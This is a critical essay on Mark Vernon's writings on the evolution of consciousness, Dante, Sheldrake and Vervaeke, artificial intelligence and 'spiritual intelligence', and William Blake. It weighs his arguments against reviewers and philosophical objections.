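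Barfield called the last phase "final participation", which doesn't quite match Vernon's term. In *Saving the Appearances* (1957), Barfield argued that medieval people still had a good deal of original participation, and he placed final participation mostly in the future. In Vernon's account, people lost the connection, regained it for some 1,500 years and lost it again. His version is more hopeful, because people who regained the connection once could do so again, although one earlier cycle is weak evidence for a second. If the same medieval Christians can illustrate either the first phase or the third, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the scheme.

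### Words, minds and selection

The most basic objection is that a change in language need not reflect a change in consciousness. Russians use one word, *ruka*, for both the hand and the arm, but they can still tell the two apart. A Greek who used *pneuma* for both wind and spirit may have been able to do the same. Homer, whose poems are older than any surviving use of *pneuma*, already had another word for wind, *anemos*. Barfield's defenders could answer that *anemos* is related to the Latin *anima*, meaning breath or soul, and that his case rests on a pattern across many words and languages.

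The linguist Elizabeth Closs Traugott confirmed the pattern. She found that the meanings of words regularly shift from outward situations towards inner ones, as when people who can "grasp" a rope begin to "grasp" an argument. But she explained the shift by how people use words in conversation, and the same process continues today among people with modern minds. *Lexicography and the Evolution of Consciousness*, an article on Barfield's study of English words, credits him with explaining why language changed as well as describing how, but acknowledges that linguists have taken relatively little notice. One good reason for them to prefer explanations like Traugott's is that these don't require a change in consciousness.

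What people wrote about is better evidence. Vernon mentions a study which found the New Testament markedly more introspective than the Old. He probably means a 2012 study by Carlos Diuk and colleagues, who used a computer to measure how close ancient texts came in meaning to the word "introspection", and found a rise in both the biblical and the Greco-Roman writings. This fits Barfield's story, though Paul's letters would sound more introspective than Israelite laws and chronicles whenever they were written. People probably came to pay more attention to their inner lives and found more ways to talk about them. The ancients may also have experienced the wind itself differently, but we can't establish that stronger claim from words alone.

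They are even less able to show that consciousness evolves in a particular direction. In *Christianity & Consciousness*, Vernon says that the evolution of consciousness has an inner purpose and leads to freedom. Barfield was a follower of Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian founder of the spiritual movement anthroposophy, who taught that consciousness develops according to a spiritual plan. Readers commenting on *Mark Vernon's "A Secret History of Christianity," review by Wesley Schantz* (2019) noticed that Steiner doesn't appear in Vernon's book. Leaving him out makes the theory easier for newcomers to approach, but it also makes Barfield's idea of a purpose seem to come more from the study of words than it did.

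Saxbee saw a risk of "evidence being managed to fit a predetermined template", but still found the case convincing and thought a declining Church should not ignore it. Schantz liked the book's clarity and gave it four stars out of five, but warned that its generalisations would appal theologians and its treatment of language would irritate textual scholars. The Publishers Weekly review of *A Secret History of Christianity* was the harshest, calling the book "slipshod" and complaining that Barfield's stages obscured more than they clarified.

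Vernon has to leave out most of three thousand years in a short book, but he should not have left out Eastern Orthodox Christians. They had no Reformation and kept a strong mystical tradition, so they would be an obvious test of whether the Reformation did the damage. The book is more persuasive as an interpretation of why Jesus mattered to people around the Mediterranean than as a general law of history.

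### Back towards God

The book settled Vernon's own difficulty with Jesus. He told the Church Times in 2019 that he was "one of these odd liberal Christians" who find Jesus an awkward figure, and that Barfield had given him an account of Jesus he "could really own at last". In this account, Jesus was both a historical figure and part of Vernon's inner life. Vernon cited the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart, who thought the most important incarnation was the one happening now.

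He has also described an argument that brought him back to a theistic view after what he called a Nietzschean death of God. He reasoned that if imagination went on only inside people's heads, it would repeat itself and eventually run out, yet great music leaves people feeling that they have received something new. He concluded that imagination must share in what Barfield called the inside of the whole world. The argument is weak as proof, because an atheist could answer that Bach drew on centuries of other people's music, which came from outside him but not from God.

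His return to God is clearer than his return to Christianity. Schantz noticed that Vernon neither professes nor rejects Christian faith anywhere in *A Secret History*. Vernon has said he doesn't know whether Christianity will revive, and he is open to the possibility that something else will replace it.

### Dante, canto by canto

Vernon has said that therapy is good at taking people into the inferno but less good at getting them up through purgatory, and that Dante helped him with the second part. In the *Divine Comedy*, Dante wakes lost in a dark wood and travels through hell, purgatory and heaven, guided first by the Roman poet Virgil and then by Beatrice, the woman he had loved. Vernon worked through the poem in a series of online talks, and Angelico Press published his *Dante's Divine Comedy: A Guide for the Spiritual Journey* in 2021, seven hundred years after Dante's death.

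The book has a short chapter for each of the hundred cantos. Vernon retells the canto and then considers what it means for Dante's inner life and the reader's. He felt that other guides covered the poetry, history and theology well enough but few treated the journey as a revelation. In his view, the journey mainly changes how Dante sees.

Vernon worked out one example at length in an earlier essay, *Dante, Erotic Love and the Path to God* (2020), on Canto 9 of the *Purgatorio*. Dante falls asleep on the lower slopes of Mount Purgatory and dreams that an eagle snatches him up into fire, as Jove carried off the boy Ganymede. He wakes terrified, and Virgil tells him that a lady from heaven, Lucia, came while he slept and carried him gently up the mountain. So Dante had experienced help as violence, almost as rape. Vernon thinks Dante has to keep both images in mind, the snatching and the carrying,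 before his idea of erotic love can change from possession to participation. He thinks erotic love needs transforming, and that Christians have been too quick to condemn it.

Dante then comes to a gate with three steps. The first is so polished that he sees his reflection, the second is dark and cracked, and the third is red as blood from a vein. Commentators usually take them as stages of penance. Vernon prefers to read them in light of the dream, with Dante seeing himself, learning to tolerate the troubling desires he finds, and then being able to let the same passion carry him upward.

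This is a good reading of the dream, because the gap between what Dante feels and what Lucia does is plainly in the poem. It works less well for the steps. Vernon contrasts his reading with the allegorical ones, but his is an allegory too, with therapy in place of confession. His essay also leaves out the angel who sits above the steps with a sword and St Peter's keys, and who cuts seven letters into Dante's forehead, one for each of the deadly sins. Dante can't get through the gate by understanding himself better, because he has to ask the angel, who has authority over it, to open it.

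In his Church Times review, *Dante's Divine Comedy*, Boardman (2021) singled out the Canto 9 chapter as a good example of Vernon's insight. Boardman, a London vicar who also writes about Italian culture, thought that Vernon's training as a psychotherapist opened "a very special reflective door" into Dante, though he noted that Vernon says little about the verse itself. In her Beshara Magazine review, also titled *Dante's Divine Comedy*, Vellacott was relieved to escape the usual mass of notes but missed maps of hell, purgatory and heaven. She also thought readers might tire of hearing so often that Dante meant his poem to transform them. Dante did mean it to, though, since near the top of the mountain of purgatory Beatrice tells him to write down what he sees for the good of a world that lives badly.

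The classicist Nicholas Richardson, writing as a traditional Catholic, was much less convinced. In *Dante Reinterpreted*, he praised Vernon's lively storytelling and his account of how souls trap themselves, but argued that Vernon reshapes Dante to suit modern spirituality. Vernon tends to treat hell as a stage from which some souls, perhaps all, may eventually escape, and Richardson found no sign that Dante thought so. He is surely right on this, since the inscription over Dante's hell says that it lasts for ever and tells those who enter to abandon hope.

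The two reviewers also disagreed about Vernon's treatment of Muhammad, whom Dante puts in hell among those who cause division. Boardman thought it "appropriately contemporary", while Richardson thought Vernon spent several pages trying and failing to reconcile Dante's view with his own admiration for Sufi writings. Vernon could have got some help from Dante, who places the Muslim philosophers Avicenna and Averroes, along with Saladin, among the virtuous pagans in Limbo. But they are still in hell, and Dante never suggests that their path leads to heaven.

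Richardson disagrees most deeply with Vernon about truth. He quotes Vernon's statement that "the deepest truths are found in subjectivity, not objectivity", and replies that for Dante everything depended on objective truth, which flows down from God through reason and revelation. Vernon needs some objective truth too, because if nothing outside Dante had answered his longing, there would have been no Lucia to carry him and the eagle would have been only a dream.

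## Online conversations, artificial intelligence and William Blake

Like his guide to Dante, much of Vernon's later work began as online talks, usually with one other person. His most regular partner is Rupert Sheldrake, a Cambridge-trained biologist who has worked mostly outside the scientific mainstream since the 1980s. Vernon released their hundredth dialogue on his podcast, *Inner Life, Talks and Thoughts*, in February 2026. They held it before an audience in Hampstead parish church and discussed King Charles's philosophy of harmony.

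### Sheldrake, Vervaeke and Rebel Wisdom

Sheldrake is best known for "morphic resonance", the hypothesis that nature has a kind of memory. If rats in one laboratory learn a maze, he thinks rats elsewhere should then learn it faster, even if no signal passes between them. Scientists widely reject this, as well as his claims about telepathy in people and dogs, because he has no plausible mechanism and other researchers have not confirmed his results. In 1990 he and the neurobiologist Steven Rose tested whether successive batches of chicks would grow warier of a yellow light that earlier chicks had learned to associate with feeling sick. Rose concluded that they hadn't, but Sheldrake thought the same data showed that they had.

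Some of the dialogues don't depend on any of this. In May 2025 Sheldrake and Vernon asked whether the laws of nature might be more like habits, a respectable philosophical question that Charles Sanders Peirce had raised in the nineteenth century. But in July they discussed both training people to see without their eyes and *The Telepathy Tapes*, a hit podcast whose makers claim that some autistic children who don't speak can read minds. In his notes on the episode, Vernon looks forward to the day "when the materialist paradigm passes". Critics point out that the children often spell out their answers with help from an adult who knows the correct answer. Even someone who rejects materialism could want the test repeated with the adult out of the room.

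In May 2026 they compared the disciples' encounters with the risen Jesus to modern reports of people seeing dead relatives, dogs and cats. Vernon thinks this comparison arguably makes better sense of the resurrection than the physical revival of a corpse. David Jenkins, his bishop at Billingham, had also doubted that a corpse was revived.

Vernon also engaged with the work of John Vervaeke, a psychologist and cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. Vervaeke's lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis* had more than seven million views by the time of Theos' *John Vervaeke on fundamentalism, trauma and embodying wisdom* (2023). The "meaning crisis" is his term for a widespread modern loss of connection to self, others and world. Vernon first responded to the lectures as an outside commentator in What Is Emerging's *John Vervaeke, Romanticism & Owen Barfield*, which takes up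 the series where it reaches the Romantics and offers Barfield's final participation as a way forward.

Vervaeke then invited Vernon on to his own channel, probably in 2020, for the Voices with Vervaeke conversation *Participation and The Secret history of Christianity*. He told Vernon that he had arrived independently at the idea of "participatory knowing", which people have through being involved with something, and had found Barfield when he looked for earlier thinkers with the same idea. He used addiction to show how involvement can fail. When a heavy drinker gives up friends and interests, drink seems like the only option left, so the drinker gives up more. Vervaeke calls this "reciprocal narrowing". In "reciprocal opening", a person and their world enlarge each other, which he thinks has a lot to do with finding life meaningful.

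The two men largely agreed about reason. Vernon borrowed Coleridge's distinction between fantasy, which plays with what people already know, and imagination, which can take them beyond it. He said that reason sorts through what imagination produces, and that this sorting probably has very little to do with whether an idea is coherent or logical. That goes too far. Vernon admires Socrates, and the boys Socrates questions in the *Lysis* run out of answers only because each one contradicts something they have already accepted.

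They differ more over God. Vervaeke describes himself as a non-theist and wants practices that restore connection without requiring belief. Vernon's complaint against Don Cupitt, that believers have to supply all the energy themselves, applies less well to Vervaeke, who thinks meaning arises between people and a real world that responds to them. This makes his system open even without God.

Vervaeke also belonged to the circle around Rebel Wisdom, a British media platform. P2P Foundation Wiki's *Rebel Wisdom* dates its founding to late 2017 and its launch to 2018. Its founders were David Fuller, a filmmaker who had worked for the BBC and Channel 4 News, and Alexander Beiner, a writer and meditation teacher. They made documentaries and long interviews for YouTube about what they called "sensemaking", because they believed traditional media could not handle what Rebel Wisdom described as a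 "civilisational-level crisis of ideas". The platform seems to have closed in late 2022. Its newest episode on Audible, an interview with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, came out on 28 September that year. Fuller later discussed the decision to shut it down in Other Life's *How the intellectual dark web ended with David Fuller*.

Vernon shared the platform's interests and some of its guests, but he didn't found or run it, and no appearance by him is easy to trace. He may have been a guest at some point, since the record of a single interview could easily be lost after a platform closes.

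### Spiritual intelligence

Vernon's interest in AI goes back at least to an earlier dialogue with Sheldrake, which he says started from Google's breakthrough in predicting how proteins fold. He explored the subject further through the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR), a fellowship of people who work where the two fields meet. For about two years, a society project convened by Fraser Watts, a psychologist of religion, brought together technologists, philosophers, anthropologists and theologians, including McGilchrist and Rowan Williams, the former Archbishop of Canterbury. They hoped that clever machines might prompt people to ask again what human intelligence is. Vernon wrote *Spiritual Intelligence in Seven Steps* (2022) as part of the project.

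In *AI and Spiritual Intelligence*, an essay for Beshara Magazine, Vernon (2023) describes spiritual intelligence as an awareness that works through intuition as well as concepts and is akin to moral, aesthetic and social sensitivity. He believes that all the great spiritual and philosophical traditions recognise it. A nurse, for instance, may know from the charts that a patient is dying, and may also know, by sensing it, that the patient has had enough of talking about treatment today. Vernon thinks the same capacity can reach much further, to whatever lies "just over the horizon of our awareness", and in the end to God.

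Psychologists had argued about spiritual intelligence long before this. Howard Gardner, who made the idea of multiple intelligences famous, declined in 2000 to add a spiritual one to his list, partly because so much of it concerned how an experience feels. The nurse's hunch is easier to defend than a sense that all being is one, because the patient can correct the hunch. Vernon says that ideas need "moral, aesthetic and relational testing", but those tests seem better at showing whether a belief makes people kinder or more alive than whether it is true.

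He also draws on Williams's 2023 lecture for the project, which was about how the way people attend to the world affects what they find there. Vernon says modern people attend by measuring and comparing, while people in earlier cultures took part in the life around them through ritual, art, worship and divination. The general point is good, but divination is an odd example, since people have usually gone to diviners, as they now look at forecasts, to find out what will happen.

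### The 2023 case against panic

Vernon wrote the Beshara essay when AI experts were signing public letters calling for a moratorium on AI development. He explains that in psychoanalysis, hysteria is a defence, and the panic hides something a person can't bear to think about. He suggests that modern societies have put their hopes in perfectible machines and now fear that everything they trusted is about to turn on them. To his credit, he asks whether this reading is complacent.

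It may well explain why some people panicked, but it can't show that they had nothing to worry about, just as Freud's account of a frightened child's need for a father can't show that God doesn't exist. Vernon sees this clearly when the subject is religion.

His next argument is about money. The technologists on the ISSR project told him that their industry "trades on the future", from self-driving cars to colonies on Mars, and that fear keeps expectations high just as well as hope does. One experienced coder added that some people in AI see themselves as masters of the universe. This is a good reason to discount what a company says about its own product, but not to dismiss Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The industry's promises also sometimes come true. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several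 American cities, though there are still no colonies on Mars.

In *10 ways to understand AI*, an undated talk that covers much of the same material, Vernon urges listeners not to respond to the hype with "another lockdown, this time on AI development". He accepts that machines have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone, but says it was never a very good test. He thinks people may come to see AI as a tool and not a master.

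### Galaxies and minds

The most interesting argument in the essay comes from Vernon's days as a physics student. It runs roughly like this:

1. A computer model of something is not the thing itself. Vernon's old tutor, a cosmologist, simulates the movements of galaxies from the Big Bang to the present, and has never suggested that he is making universes inside his computers.
2. An AI system is a computer model of thinking.
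3. So an AI system doesn't think, and people who call it a mind have confused the model with the reality.

The tutor evidently enjoyed keeping theory and reality apart. Vernon told Vervaeke that he had a poster outside his office saying that dark energy doesn't exist. (It was presumably dark matter, as cosmologists only began to speak of dark energy in 1998, long after Vernon had left Durham.)

The first step holds for galaxies because a simulated galaxy has no mass. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in 1980, pointing out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a computer that simulates a waiter adding up a bill does add it up, and the customer can pay the total. A program that simulates a chess player plays chess. Copying the steps of activities like these closely enough is the same as doing them. The argument therefore depends on whether thinking is more like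 mass or more like addition, which the galaxy example doesn't show.

The second step isn't secure either. Developers train a language model to predict text and carry out tasks, then check whether it has carried them out. They don't check it against a brain, as a cosmologist checks a simulation against observations of the sky.

The word "mind" covers both problem-solving and consciousness. Problem-solving seems like addition, because a correct solution is correct whoever or whatever produces it. Consciousness may be different, and philosophers still disagree about whether any computation could be enough for it. Vernon thinks human intelligence has more to do with presence and participation than with calculation. If he is right, a machine could be very good at solving problems and still lack those qualities. But he has to argue for that view directly, because the comparison with galaxies only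 works for someone who already accepts it.

Vernon also suggested that AI might have reached a plateau. He wrote that language models were using up the available text and starting to fill the supply with their own, so later models might end up training on AI output. He called this forecast as questionable as any other. The worry was reasonable in 2023, but progress did not stall. Developers found other ways to improve their models, including training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

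This doesn't refute Vernon's claim about minds, since a system could prove a theorem without being aware of anything. But it does contradict his claim that AI "processes what is concrete and known", because nobody knew how to prove the conjecture, which is not very concrete either. He also attributed analogy to spiritual intelligence and only algorithms to AI, although Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that the language model GPT-3 did as well as students, or better, on many analogy problems. His contrast between AI and what people learn by having bodies and going through "longing, suffering, bewilderment and love" is stronger.

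### Intelligence everywhere

Vernon continued to discuss machines in a talk he released in April 2025. He traced anxiety about them to Moorish Spain, where windmills, astrolabes and ingenious clocks arrived along with new arguments about Aristotle. He hoped that the philosophers of that time, including Avicenna and Averroes, could help people now, and he was drawn to the idea that many minds echo one intelligence.

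Vernon took this thought much further in *The Campaign For Real Intelligence*, an essay that seems to date from May 2026. He says intelligence is a matter of perception, not calculation, and that it "enlivens and sustains all things". He cites a biochemist who describes the intelligence of molecules and a conservationist who says he receives something from the intelligence of oaks. He invites readers to choose a nearby object, such as a tree or a book, and ask whether they can commune with the intelligence it carries.

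This makes his view of AI harder to state. If there is intelligence even in "so-called inanimate things", a computer presumably has some too. Vernon could consistently say that the chip shares in this intelligence as a stone does, and that the program running on it adds nothing. But he would need to explain why arranging molecules into an oak makes a difference when arranging them into a computer doesn't. He says only that an AI may approximate how molecules behave, while the molecules themselves "are other".

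He is more convincing when he draws on a medieval distinction between *ratio*, working things out step by step, and *intellectus*, seeing directly that something is true. Most people have followed every line of a proof and only later seen why it works. But Vernon adds that all creatures share in *intellectus* to some extent, which was not the usual medieval view. Thomas Aquinas, for example, thought that humans and angels had intellect but animals did not.

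Vernon draws on William Blake in *Misenchantment and the dazzle of AI*, an undated talk. By "misenchantment" he seems to mean that people have fallen under the wrong spell. He says the speed of the silicon chip "creates an illusion of thought", and that the chip is very useful but comes out of a spirit of "reduction, control, compression". Speed is certainly part of what impresses people, but a chip running a million times slower would reach the same answer, and a person who thought a million times slower would look pretty unintelligent too. The remark about control is more telling, and Blake created a character who represents it.

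### *Awake!*

Urizen, the lawgiver in William Blake's invented mythology, measures the world and then gets trapped in his measurements. Blake (1757–1827) earned a meagre living in London as an engraver and saw angels from childhood. Vernon's *Awake! William Blake and the Power of the Imagination* came out in Britain in June 2025 and in the United States that September. He launched it at St James's Piccadilly, the church where Blake was baptised.

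Vernon says he wanted to present Blake both as a sharp critic of ideas that were taking hold in his time and have shaped ours, and as a Christian mystic who lived every day with angels and the dead. He says people routinely neglect both sides. Vernon refuses to explain Blake's visions as illness and thinks readers should try to live a little as Blake did.

Vernon's argument depends on what Blake meant by imagination. Blake wrote that when the sun rose he didn't see a round disc like a gold coin, but a host of angels singing. He knew the sun was round, but he objected to people seeing only the disc. He called this limited perception "single vision" and described wider kinds. Vernon follows him through four states of perception, from the confined world of Ulro through Generation and Beulah to Eternity. He maintains that imagination reveals what is real, while fantasy only makes things up.

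Vernon also uses Blake to criticise the Romantics. In a talk at Cambridge, he argued that they tried to recover feeling without showing how it could lead to truth, and that ungrounded feeling ends in sentimentality, fundamentalism or reactionary nationalism. This useful warning also applies to Vernon's own project, since a nationalist may feel that imagination has revealed something real about the nation. Blake would probably look at how the visionary treats other people, because he put forgiveness at the centre of Christianity.

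Taking Blake at his word is difficult. According to his Victorian biographer Alexander Gilchrist, a lady once asked Blake where he had seen a lovely vision. "Here, madam," he said, and touched his forehead. A sceptic can take this as an admission that he made the vision up. Vernon can answer that Blake didn't think imagination was confined to the head, and much of Blake's writing supports this reading. But a reader can accept that Blake believed this without sharing his belief.

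Vernon is less careful in a related talk about Blake on "the disaster of atheism". He starts from Blake's remark that a preacher of "Natural Morality or Natural Religion" can never be a friend of the human race. Blake addressed that part of *Jerusalem* to the Deists, who believed in a creator but thought reason and nature could teach people all they needed to know about him. Blake was therefore attacking people who believed in God, though Vernon may be right that modern atheists inherited some Deist ideas.

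Williams called *Awake!* "the best overall study of Blake" he had come across in a very long time. He was endorsing the book and had worked with Vernon on the ISSR project, so his praise carries less weight than a stranger's review would. McGilchrist, another colleague from the project, recorded an admiring conversation about the book. The Blake scholar Jason Whittaker challenged Vernon more. Vernon said he had enjoyed their discussion because they had "our differences", including over whether Blake was a mystic or a visionary. The distinction matters because many mystics try to leave images behind on the way to God, whereas Blake made them almost constantly.

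### Too many meanings

*Finding Meaning in Secular Times*, an interview that Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions published in December 2025, returns to the meaning crisis. Vernon now thinks the problem is an excess of opposing meanings, no longer emptiness. He tells Elizabeth Rovere, host of the podcast *Wonderstruck*, that these meanings are all spread out on a "horizontal flatland" where it is hard to tell one path from another. People have lost the "vertical dimension", by which he means soul, spirit and the divine.

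This differs from Vervaeke's account, but both could be true. Someone who feels disconnected may try meditation, Stoicism and a men's group within a year, and end up with more meanings but no more connection. A podcast with well over a hundred episodes on saints, tantra, Dante and telepathy adds to the number of meanings on offer.

A vertical dimension might not reduce it either. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants all believed in God, and still fought wars over what he required of them. Vernon would presumably reply that mystics from different traditions agree more than their churches do. In the interview he moves easily from Blake to a fourteenth-century English contemplative to the Sufis. But the mystics agree most when somebody picks out the sentences that match, and people lost among meanings would still have to choose whom to trust.

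He makes the same complaint about his own profession. Clients come because they are suffering, and therapists offer them one technique after another. Much of this helps, he says, but there is always "another residue of trauma" to deal with, and therapists often don't know what to do with the transcendent. Many trainings do leave the subject alone, though Carl Jung gave religion a large place in his psychology, and Alcoholics Anonymous has since the 1930s asked its members to rely on a higher power.

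Vernon doesn't argue with sceptical clients, because an argument would only give them another idea to reject. He listens for aporia, and then looks for language that connects with them. He likes a phrase from the anonymous work *The Cloud of Unknowing*, which tells readers to put everything they think they know under a "cloud of forgetting" and wait with a "dart of longing love".

A good therapist could do this gently. But people who have run out of answers are unusually open to suggestion, so a therapist who believes there is something divine in the silence has a particular duty to leave them free to find nothing there.
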